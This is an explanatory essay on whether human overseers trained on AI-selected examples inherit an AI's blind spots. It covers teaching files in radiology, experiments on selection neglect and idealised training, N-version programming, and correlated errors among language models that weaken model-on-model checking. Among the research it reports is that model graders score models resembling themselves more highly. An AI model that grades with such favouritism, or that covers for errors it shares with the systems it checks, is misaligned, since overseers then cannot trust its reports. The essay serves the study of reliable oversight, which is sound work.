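# Training human overseers on AI-selected examples: do they inherit the AI's blind spots?

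## What does it mean to learn from AI-selected material?

AI-selected material is any training case, text or answer that an AI system has chosen, ranked, summarised or labelled for a person who is learning a skill. Teachers and textbook editors have always picked examples for students, and their choices had gaps too. But now the same kind of system, sometimes the same model, may both pick the examples and produce the work that the learner later has to check. Lawmakers rely on such checks. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that Article 14 of the European AI Act makes human oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems. If training leaves overseers with the system's own weaknesses, they may catch fewer of its errors than expected.

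Suppose a radiology resident, a doctor in specialist training, practises on a teaching file of a few hundred old chest X-rays, each with its diagnosis. A senior radiologist might once have built the file from memorable patients, but here software searched the hospital's archive, picked and ordered the images, and wrote a label and a line of explanation under each. The software regularly misses small collapsed lungs, where a sliver of air sits at the very top of the chest and the collarbone hides its edge. It therefore fills the "collapsed lung" section with large, obvious examples and labels the small ones "normal". Some years later, the resident is a qualified radiologist who reads and signs X-ray reports drafted by an AI that runs on the same model. Will the radiologist notice the small collapsed lungs that the drafts leave out?

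The resident also had supervisors, textbooks and patients whose later scans showed what the first one didn't. Any of these could have filled the gap, but it could also have persisted, because people seldom look for disease in something they have learned to see as normal.

The radiologist who signs the drafts is an overseer, a person whose job is to check an AI's outputs and correct or stop them when they are wrong. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, distinguish overseers from users. In their example, the user is a patient talking to a mental-health chatbot, and the overseer is someone else who watches the exchange for signs of danger. Overseers may be experts in the task, such as doctors or judges, or people without that expertise who have learned to recognise an AI's failures. Either way, they need to know the system well enough to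 tell when it has gone wrong, and much of that knowledge has to come from training.

A blind spot is a kind of case on which an AI errs systematically, like the small collapsed lungs. Scattered mistakes do a learner much less harm. Suppose 30 of 1,000 X-rays show a small collapsed lung, and software labels 97% of the 1,000 correctly. If its 30 mistakes fall at random, about one of them lands on a small collapsed lung, and the resident sees the other 29 with the right label. If all 30 mistakes fall on the small collapsed lungs, the resident sees every one of them marked normal. The software is 97% accurate in both cases, but the resident can still learn the diagnosis when the mistakes are scattered, whereas the blind spot teaches them to read small collapsed lungs as normal.

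### Four ways an AI shapes the material

An AI that selects training material determines which cases the learner sees. Its selection can leave gaps in the learner's knowledge or give a false sense of how common something is. For example, a radiology resident may study only genuine, correctly labeled X-rays and still see so few small collapsed lungs that the condition seems too rare to look for.

Ranking keeps every case in the file but puts some at the back, so the harm depends on how far the learner reads. A resident who reads all 300 cases loses little, but one who reads only the first 40 before an exam is in effect learning from a selected file and gets a skewed idea of what is typical.

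When an AI summarises a case, it selects which details the learner sees. Pradhan's *From chalkboards to chatbots* lists summarising among the uses of AI in medical education, where software can condense clinical case histories and draft learning questions. Suppose an AI shortens a patient's history from four pages to a paragraph and drops the long flight the week before a blood clot. Even if the diagnosis given at the end is correct, the learner practises without a clue that a careful doctor would have used. After enough of these summaries, the learner is used to histories with the irrelevant details already removed, which real patients don't provide.

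When an AI labels or explains a case, it attaches an answer and sometimes a reason. It can then teach something plainly false, such as by labelling an image of a collapsed lung "normal". It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, such as by basing a diagnosis on an unrelated shadow. That error may stay hidden until a patient has the shadow without the disease.

False labels are probably the easiest of these errors to find, because a CT scan or a sceptical colleague can contradict them. Missing cases are harder to notice because the trainee has nothing to check. In practice, the channels also overlap. When a trainee asks a medical chatbot a question, the system picks sources, condenses them and states a conclusion in one reply, so a researcher who finds a bad effect can't easily tell which step caused it.

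### What the learner can carry away

Overseers inherit an AI's errors if they make its characteristic errors when it is no longer present. In the example, the radiologist would read an X-ray without a draft report and call a small collapsed lung normal. One such miss proves little, since small collapsed lungs are hard for everybody to spot. To show inheritance, we would have to find that the radiologist misses them more often than radiologists who trained on other files.

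Independent error detection is the ability to recognise that an AI is wrong without help from that AI or from another that makes similar mistakes. A person can lack this ability without having inherited the AI's blind spots. For example, a radiologist who looks at the top of the lung and has no idea what it shows has no grounds to overrule the AI's draft. Inheriting the blind spots is worse, because the radiologist then agrees with the draft, and on those cases the second reading adds little to the first.

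Medical educators already have names for some related problems. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, discusses deskilling, never-skilling, mis-skilling and the older idea of automation bias, citing earlier work for the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example | With the AI switched off |
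|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Following a machine's advice over contrary evidence while the advice is on view | A radiologist sees a faint line at the top of the lung, reads "no abnormality" in the draft and signs | The radiologist reports the line |
| Deskilling | Losing a skill one once had | A consultant who read X-rays alone for twenty years works from AI drafts for five | The consultant misses lines they used to catch |
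| Never-skilling | Failing to acquire a skill because an AI did the work during training | A trainee asks a chatbot for the likely diagnoses before thinking of any | The trainee struggles to produce a list |
| Mis-skilling | Learning something false or harmful because an AI taught it | A resident learns from wrong labels that the faint line is normal | The resident sees the line and calls it normal |

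In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen describes a trainee doctor who sees a confusing new patient and asks an AI for the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, before writing any assessment. Nguyen worries that a trainee who never makes the first list never learns how to make one, and that a doctor with weak reasoning will be an unreliable check on the AI's.

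Automation bias occurs only when the AI's advice is visible, so a test with the AI switched off won't detect it. To tell never-skilling from mis-skilling, an examiner has to look at which wrong answers people give. Someone who never acquired the skill tends to make varied mistakes, while someone whom an AI has mis-skilled repeats the AI's mistake. Mis-skilling is therefore the closest to inheritance. The distinction isn't always clear, though. A resident who has never seen a small collapsed lung may also call it normal because it looks more like the normal X-rays in the file than like anything else there, even though every label was correct.

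Nobody knows how often any of this happens. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 papers on deskilling and medical AI, found by searching three databases and following up citations. Six were based on interviews, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays, conceptual analyses and opinion pieces. The concerns in these papers are informed, but none of the papers reports an experiment. Natali and colleagues, who call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition", say that systematic evidence is lacking and acknowledge that AI can also work as a training tool that builds clinical judgment.

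In medicine, a later scan or operation usually reveals the truth. People who supervise the most capable AI systems often get no such confirmation, and some of the work is too long or too difficult for any of them to judge alone. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise such work, usually with AI help. For example, a person who must approve a program of 50,000 lines might have a second model list suspected faults, or might judge a debate between two models, one arguing for the program and one against. This help makes the job manageable, but it also makes the person depend on the helper. If the helper and the supervised system share a blind spot, the helper will miss the fault, and only the person's own knowledge or a test outside both models can find it. If the person was also trained on AI-selected examples, they may have the same blind spot.

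### How many trainees already learn this way

The largest count concerns OpenEvidence, a chatbot-like service that summarizes medical evidence for clinicians. In October 2026 *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who use it. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Young doctors use it most. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, reports the study's use ratios relative to each group's share of the workforce as 1.84 for residents and fellows and 2.54 for physicians within a decade of graduation. Three of the study's researchers work for OpenEvidence. The company estimates that about 65% of US doctors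 used the service in April 2026, according to NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Some of them use it to study for licensing exams.

Much of this use involves questions where a wrong answer is hard to spot. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions in the *JAMA* study were outside the clinician's field. The supervisors who might correct a resident's gaps are reading AI summaries too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of 1,692 physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

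Medical students also study with AI. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026), in *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, cite an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies or assignments, most commonly to explain concepts and answer questions about medical content. They rightly warn against reading such surveys as evidence of dependence or damaged reasoning. AI summaries and explanations have clearly become ordinary, but none of these surveys measures how often software picks the cases that a trainee practises on.

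### The experiment that would answer the question

*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary, reports that the editors who introduced the *JAMA* study left open whether AI syntheses strengthen learning or bypass the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Settling this question requires more than counting users. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to AI-selected or broadly sampled material, then test them unaided on cases that the AI gets wrong.

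Before training begins, the researchers need to identify the AI's blind spots using cases whose true answer comes from a source other than the AI, such as a CT scan taken the same day. Two groups of trainees then study the same number of cases from the same archive, for the same hours and with the same amount of feedback. The AI picks the cases for one group, while the other gets a random sample, perhaps with a few cases added so that rare conditions appear. Trainees should be assigned to the groups at random, because those who choose AI tools for themselves may already differ in ability or diligence. The test should come some weeks after training, since an effect that lasts only an afternoon would hardly matter over an overseer's career.

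The test itself needs blind-spot cases and, for comparison, cases that the AI handles well but that ordinary trainees find equally hard. Let B be a group's error rate on the blind-spot cases and C its error rate on the comparison cases. The quantity of interest is

(B for the AI-selected group − B for the broad group) − (C for the AI-selected group − C for the broad group).

Suppose the trainees with the AI-selected file get 45% of the blind-spot cases wrong and the other trainees get 30% wrong, while on the comparison cases the rates are 22% and 20%. The gap between the groups is 15 percentage points on the blind-spot cases and 2 on the comparison cases, a difference of 13 points. Subtracting the 2 points removes the harm from the file being slightly less effective for training in general, and leaves the harm concentrated where the AI is weak. If the trainees with the AI-selected file also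 give the AI's particular wrong answer more often than the other trainees do, the evidence for inheritance is stronger.

A further session would test oversight directly by having trainees accept or reject the AI's answers, some right and some wrong. This session has to come after the unaided test, because once trainees see the AI's answers, automation bias mixes with the effects of the training. The researchers must also count the correct answers that trainees reject; otherwise someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

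With four groups, the researchers could separate two of the channels. They would pair each type of selection (AI or broad) with each type of label (AI or verified) to find out whether missing cases or wrong labels do more damage.

Running all this on real residents would be awkward. A hospital could not ethically leave half its trainees with labels it knows to be wrong, so it would have to correct them afterwards, and a model update might change the AI's blind spots before the test. Nonalgorithmic proposes the easier approach of measuring how residents who consult an AI first perform on the same problems without it, at the start and end of training. This would show whether unaided skill grows, but not why, and it could miss inheritance altogether unless the problems included the AI's known blind spots.

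Studies that lack parts of the full design can still be informative, depending on which parts they have. It matters whether an AI actually shaped the training material, whether a comparison group learned from broader material, and whether learners took the test without the AI. Most important is whether the test included cases the AI gets wrong. Without those cases, AI-trained learners can score well and still miss the errors an overseer is needed to catch.

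## What does a check lose when the checker shares the AI's errors?

A human check helps only when the AI is wrong and the human is right. How often that happens depends on how accurate each of them is and whether they make errors on the same cases. Their errors are correlated if they fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. An overseer who learned from AI-selected examples may share many of the AI's errors.

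Suppose an AI and a radiologist separately decide whether each X-ray is normal. Let p_a be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, p_h the share the human gets wrong, and r the correlation between their errors. When r is zero, the two are wrong together only as often as chance would have it. The probability that both get a case wrong is

p_a p_h + r √(p_a(1 − p_a) p_h(1 − p_h))

The first term is the rate for two judges whose errors are unrelated, and the second adds the overlap. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation.

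Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and the human on 20%. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both are wrong on 1% of cases, so the human misses 20% of the AI's errors. If r is 0.3, both are wrong on about 3.6% of cases, and the human misses about 72% of the AI's errors. The human's error rate is 20% either way, but when r is 0.3, more of those errors fall on cases the AI also gets wrong.

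| Correlation r | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors that the human misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 72% |
| 0.46 | 5.0% | 100% |

In this example r can't go above about 0.46. It could reach 1 only if the human and the AI were wrong on exactly the same cases, and the human makes four times as many mistakes as the AI. Out of 1,000 cases, the human's 200 errors can include all 50 of the AI's, but the other 150 have to fall where the AI is right. A correlation of 0.3 is about two-thirds of the maximum, at which the human would catch none of the AI's errors.

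The formula counts each answer only as right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. With more than two options, the human and the AI can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement might still prompt someone to look again.

### A better score and a worse check

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 40 show the small collapsed lungs in the AI's blind spot. The AI gets all 40 wrong, along with 10 others. One radiologist trained on a broad set of cases and is right 80% of the time on every kind of X-ray. Another trained on AI-selected cases and is right 95% of the time outside the blind spot but only 30% inside it.

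| | Broad training | AI-selected training |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 80% | 92.4% |
| AI errors missed, out of 50 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Correct AI answers disputed, out of 950 | 190 | 47.5 |
| Correlation with the AI's errors | 0 | 0.43 |

The second radiologist would rank far ahead of the first on any ordinary exam. The blind spot makes up only 4% of the cases, so a drop in accuracy there from 95% to 30% lowers the overall score by 2.6 percentage points. But when checking this AI, the second radiologist misses nearly three times as many errors as the first. Almost all of those misses are small collapsed lungs, so the harm falls mostly on patients with that condition.

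The first radiologist, however, disputes four times as many correct answers as the second, raising about eight extra false alarms for each extra error caught. A hospital that had to order a scan for every dispute might not think that worthwhile. These figures are invented, and a broadly trained radiologist would probably do better than 80%.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the wing slats and flaps on its A310. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

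In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

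Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two inputs eight failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student handled only one of the two possible arrangements. Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them.

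The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

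In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' study had also used students and small programs. More importantly, that study had counted identical faults and never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then ran such a test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's own data, a vote among three programs still failed about 17 times less often than a single program did, and they never claimed that the method was useless.

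In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the trial cases. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many programs shared the most common fault, which was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one very bad program. Voting can't help when two of the three share a mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

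People and machines can fail together too. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to a person who checks X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help. They treated the reader and the computer as two parts of one system, whose reliability depends on how often both fail on the same film.

### Can a second model supply the independence?

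Adding a second AI is not an easy remedy when the overseer's errors overlap with the first AI's, because language models share many of their errors. A second model that makes the same mistake as the first will confirm it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even greater overlap, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time.

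Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option can fool every model, and if the answer key is wrong, models that are right will appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between models' errors on estimation problems and acknowledges both possibilities. Shared misses on hard cases weaken a check as much as any other shared misses, but a faulty key makes the overlap look larger than it is.

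Using a second model from another company doesn't help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, and those of three Google models at 0.40. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers some reasons: companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again after every model update.

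More capable models don't solve the problem and may make it worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Even after this correction, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Goel and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers, and the graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One grader scored a smaller model from its own family at 71% and a rival at 67%, although the rival was more accurate. The paper's evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and doesn't show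 what causes the similarity.

The newer results from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough calculation. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, the formula implies that a second judge from this group would miss about 60% of the first one's errors, while an independent judge of the same quality would miss 8%. The researchers also tested small models that anyone can download. These were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at just 0.07 with those of the leading models, so one of them would miss about 45% of a leading model's errors. Like the broadly trained radiologist, the weaker judge catches more errors but also raises many more false alarms, disputing about a third of the correct answers.

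Adding more models brings limited gains. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a vote among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. A low average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations, though 17 problems is a small number. No vote among those models could have produced the right answer to any of the 17. If several models chose an overseer's training cases, they could likewise miss the cases that all of them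 get wrong.

### When a human check adds little

One objection is that if the AI is more accurate than the human, people could follow its advice every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should then be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

The loss depends on how disagreements between the AI and the checker are settled. In the X-ray example, the AI is right 95% of the time. If the radiologist always decides, the final accuracy is the radiologist's own, 80% or 92.4%, and the hospital would do better to use the AI without a check. If every disagreement instead leads to a CT scan that settles it, the final accuracy is 99% with the broadly trained radiologist and about 97% with the other. A person who is much less accurate than the AI can still improve the result, provided that their errors differ from the AI's and something more reliable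 than their opinion settles disagreements.

Often there is no such test, and the best available rule is to go with whoever is more confident. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives conditions under which this rule can beat both the human and the AI. If each is right 80% of the time, the correlation between their errors must be below 0.8. The limit falls toward zero as their accuracy approaches 100%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people tend to double-count evidence they share with the AI. In its model, it is better to bypass the human when the AI is very strong, and that threshold is lower when the two know many of the same things. These results are theoretical, but *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested similar conditions on real forecasting questions and found that current models did not usually meet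 them.

The objection also gets stronger as the AI's errors become rarer. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the broadly trained radiologist disputes about 200 correct answers for every error the AI makes. That is worth doing only when missing an error would be extremely harmful. It is also hard to tell whether the check works, because 1,000 cases would contain only one AI error to test it on. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that when failures in critical software have to be that rare, no feasible experiment can establish that they are independent.

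The AI's average accuracy holds only for the mix of cases it was tested on. If the same AI were used at a clinic where small collapsed lungs made up 20% of the X-rays instead of 4%, its accuracy would drop from 95% to about 79%, with 208 errors in 1,000 cases. The broadly trained radiologist would miss about 42 of those errors, and the one trained on AI-selected cases would miss about 140.

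## Do learners notice what a selected sample leaves out?

An AI with a blind spot can distort a teaching file even when every label in the file is correct. Suppose a disease looks typical in 90% of patients and atypical in 10%, and an AI recognises 95% of the typical cases but only 20% of the atypical ones. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, it finds 855 of the 900 typical cases and 20 of the 100 atypical ones. If a hospital builds its teaching file from those 875 cases, about 2.3% of the file is atypical instead of 10%. A trainee who studies 200 cases from the file will see about 5 atypical ones, compared with about 20 in a random sample of patients with the disease.

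The cases the AI missed may appear in the file as "normal" examples. If the hospital takes those examples from the patients the AI called healthy, the pool includes 80 atypical and 45 typical cases of the disease. Suppose the archive also holds 1,000 healthy patients, and the AI is right about all of them. Then 200 "normal" examples will include about 14 atypical cases and 8 typical ones. The trainee sees typical disease labeled correctly about 195 times and incorrectly about 8 times, which probably does little harm. But atypical disease is labeled incorrectly about 14 times and correctly only about 5 times. If the archive held nine healthy patients for every sick one, only about 2 of the 200 "normal" examples would be atypical disease, and the main problem would be that the trainee hardly ever sees it.

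A trainee who knew how often the AI recognises each kind of case could estimate how common each kind is. If the AI recognises 20% of atypical cases and found 5, there were about 25 in total, and if it recognises 95% of typical cases and found 195, there were about 205. Atypical cases would then make up roughly 11% of the total, which is close to the true figure. But the trainee would need to know those rates and, before that, to wonder what the AI had left out. Selection neglect means treating a filtered sample as if it were the whole, without correcting for what is missing.

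### Averaging what is on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added low ones only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants read this rule in advance and could not start until they had answered questions about it correctly.

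In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. The median answer was 120. A comparison group had the same information, because they saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their median answer was 110. Over the whole experiment, the filter cut participants' expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

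Across three versions of the filtered task, 51 of 224 participants (23%) usually answered as if the hidden numbers didn't exist, while about a third came close to the correct answer. Most of the others had no stable method, but the less consistent participants also leaned towards the numbers they could see.

Enke also tested whether people thought of the hidden numbers but couldn't work out how to allow for them. In this version, the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so the hidden ones were worth 100 each on average and there was no bias to correct. Participants ignored the hidden numbers about as often as before, which suggests that many never thought of them.

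Participants made smaller errors when the arithmetic was easier. In one pair of tasks, every number hidden after a guess of "above" was a 70, so the correction was equally simple in both. Participants who saw 130, 130, 130 and 130 still made smaller errors than those who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, presumably because they had more attention to spare. Using two numbers instead of six also reduced the error, and an on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut it by about half. Participants who first completed six practice tasks, learning the true averages as they went, ignored the hidden numbers as much as everyone else.

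A trainee with an AI-selected file is in some ways worse off than Enke's participants. Trainees usually aren't told the selection rule, and reading an X-ray takes far more attention than averaging four numbers. But Enke's participants were only estimating averages in a session of under an hour, whereas trainees are learning a skill and may also learn from patients outside the file. The experiment supports the worry that a selected file gives a false idea of how common something is, but it doesn't show that people go on to miss the cases the file left out.

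### Learning only from the projects that went ahead

Selection neglect also affects what people do. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) had participants decide whether to invest in projects that paid off if three numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 10, added up to at least 22. Participants knew this rule but saw only one of the numbers before deciding. They could also look up the outcomes of earlier projects, but only those that somebody had invested in.

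Suppose the three numbers are A, B and C, and earlier investors saw B and invested only when it was 8 or more. A newcomer sees that A is 5, so the project will succeed only if B and C add up to at least 17. The chance of that is 10%. But 30% of the recorded projects with an A of 5 succeeded, because all of them had a B of at least 8. A newcomer who trusts the record will think the project is three times as likely to succeed as it is.

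Participants could have calculated the odds themselves, but they relied heavily on the record and were too optimistic. In a second experiment, the researchers compared each person's investment choices with their choices in two lotteries, one with the true odds and one with the odds someone would infer by taking the record at face value. By this measure, an overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. A simpler rule for success reduced the error, as in Enke's experiments, but a substantial error remained.

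The naive participants did even worse when the researchers replaced one of the three human players with an unbiased computer player. This is probably because a better judge of projects invests in fewer bad ones, so the record looks even more favorable. An AI that is very good at picking clear examples of a disease could mislead trainees in the same way.

The bias disappeared when newcomers could see the feature that had led earlier investors to invest. In the example, a newcomer who also saw B would get accurate odds from the record, since past projects with the same B had all passed the same test. A teaching file that showed why the software picked each case might help similarly. Stating the selection rule may not be enough, because Enke's participants knew the rule and many still ignored it.

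Experts may also fail to account for what a selected sample leaves out. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer on companies that advertise only their best-performing mutual funds. Both experts and novice investors failed to take the selective advertising into account.

### When a tidied sample teaches better

Other experiments have found that people learn better from a distorted sample than from a faithful one. According to Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013), the psychologists Giguère and Love had participants predict the winners of Major League baseball games and told them after each prediction whether they were right. One group learned from the real results, and the other from results the researchers had rewritten so that the higher-ranked team always won. Both groups then predicted the rest of the league's games without feedback,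 and the group that had learned from the rewritten results did significantly better.

*Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes* (Bownds, 2013) quotes the study's explanation, which starts with how people use memory. Someone predicting a game recalls a few similar ones, and each counts as evidence for one side. Suppose the stronger team wins 70% of such games, and the person recalls three at random and goes with the majority. About 22% of the time, at least two of the three will be upsets, so the person will bet on the weaker team, which wins only 30% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 61%, compared with 70% for always picking the stronger team.

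More practice can't close this gap, because it gives the person more games to remember but doesn't increase how many they recall for any one decision. If the stronger team won every training game, however, it won any three games the person recalls, and the person reaches 70%. A computer program that weighs every past game doesn't have this limit, and Giguère and Love found that such programs did not benefit from tidied data.

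People still learned a true rule from the fictional results, that the better team is more likely to win. The fictional results omitted only the upsets, which nobody could have predicted from the rankings.

### An algorithm that picks the examples

Giguère and Love tidied their examples by hand, whereas Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used an algorithm to find the best examples for a learner with limited memory. Participants sorted horizontal lines into two categories. Longer lines tended to belong to category 1 and shorter ones to category 0, but with enough exceptions that even a perfect judge of length would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

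The algorithm needed a model of the learner. In the one it used, the probability that a person puts a new line in category 1 is

(b + S₁)^γ / [(b + S₁)^γ + (b + S₀)^γ]

S₁ is the total similarity between the new line and the remembered lines in category 1, and S₀ is the same for category 0. Remembered lines closest in length to the new one count most. The constant b represents irrelevant memories that add equally to both sides. The exponent γ determines how reliably a person follows the balance of evidence, and a low value corresponds to deciding after recalling only a few examples. From Giguère and Love's data, the researchers estimated γ at about 4.8 for people. If the evidence for category 1 is 10% stronger, the formula implies that a person with this γ chooses category 1 about 61% of the time. With γ ten times higher, which represents nearly unlimited memory, the figure is 99%.

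The algorithm then searched for the 20 training lines that would produce the fewest errors. For the limited learner, it chose very short and very long lines, bunched far from the boundary between the categories. The researchers compared this set with three others.

| Training lines | Predicted errors, limited memory | Predicted errors, nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
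| Spread evenly | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Bunched close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random, with the uncertain labels kept | 33.2% | 26.2% |

In a test of these predictions, 600 people each learned from one of the sets and then sorted 60 lines without feedback. People who trained on lines far from the boundary or on evenly spread lines did better, and answered more consistently, than people who trained on random lines. People who trained on lines close to the boundary did worst, even though every label they saw agreed with the better guess. Almost everyone could tell the two middle lines apart when they saw them side by side, so the difficulty was probably in remembering them.

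The far and the evenly spread sets did not differ significantly, so a teaching file could give learners the benefit of tidy labels without narrowing the range of examples. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, doubted that it had shown tidied sets to be best. The algorithm could select where to put the lines, but the researchers had fixed the labels to match the true boundary, so some tidying was built in. The only untidied sets they used for comparison were random.

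This setup is fairly close to AI-selected training, since an algorithm chose the examples and learners took the test without its help. But the algorithm used the true probabilities for every line, so it had no blind spot to pass on.

### Which cases did the tidied training help with?

The two sets of findings seem to conflict because the studies tested different skills. Enke and Barron's group tested whether people could estimate an average or a probability from a filtered sample. In the baseball experiment, people only had to predict which team would win. Someone who trained on games that the stronger team always won could get better at picking winners and still greatly overestimate how often favourites win. An overseer needs both skills, because a person who thinks exceptions almost never happen has little reason to look for them.

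The tidied training also helped on tasks where exceptions were hard to recognise. In the line experiment, test lines differed only in length, so nobody could recognise a short line that belonged with the long ones. The best strategy was to go by length and get such lines wrong. Upsets in baseball are similar if learners know only the teams' rankings. But a doctor who has learned the signs can often recognise the disease in an atypical patient from another part of the image or from the patient's history. Removing atypical patients from the file also removes the chance to learn those signs. Neither experiment included a rare subtype that people could have learned to recognise, so neither could show how tidied training affects their ability to recognise one.

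Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, come closer. They taught people to sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into normal and tumorous. One group trained on a representative range of images, while the other saw only images that an earlier rating study had found relatively unambiguous. The group trained on the easy images was more accurate when tested on a range of images, but had difficulty with images very different from those it had trained on.

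Both results are likely if the easy images make up most of the test. People can then score better overall while doing much worse on rare cases, as the hypothetical radiologist trained on AI-selected cases did. Hornsby and Love's experiment suggests where to look for such a loss, but they selected images by how hard people found them, and an AI's blind spot may include cases that people would find easy.

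Giguère and Love suggest idealised training for radiologists and baggage screeners, among others. On this evidence, it makes sense for ambiguous cases where learners have nothing more to learn from the exceptions, but it is much riskier for people whose job is to catch unusual cases that a machine has missed.

### Variety and unfamiliar cases

Most real categories are more complicated than short and long lines. A type of rock, for example, has typical specimens at its centre and many less typical ones, and the boundaries between types are often fuzzy (Nosofsky, Slaughter and McDaniel, 2019, *Learning hierarchically organized science categories*). Rocks are therefore a better test of what happens when a teacher narrows the examples.

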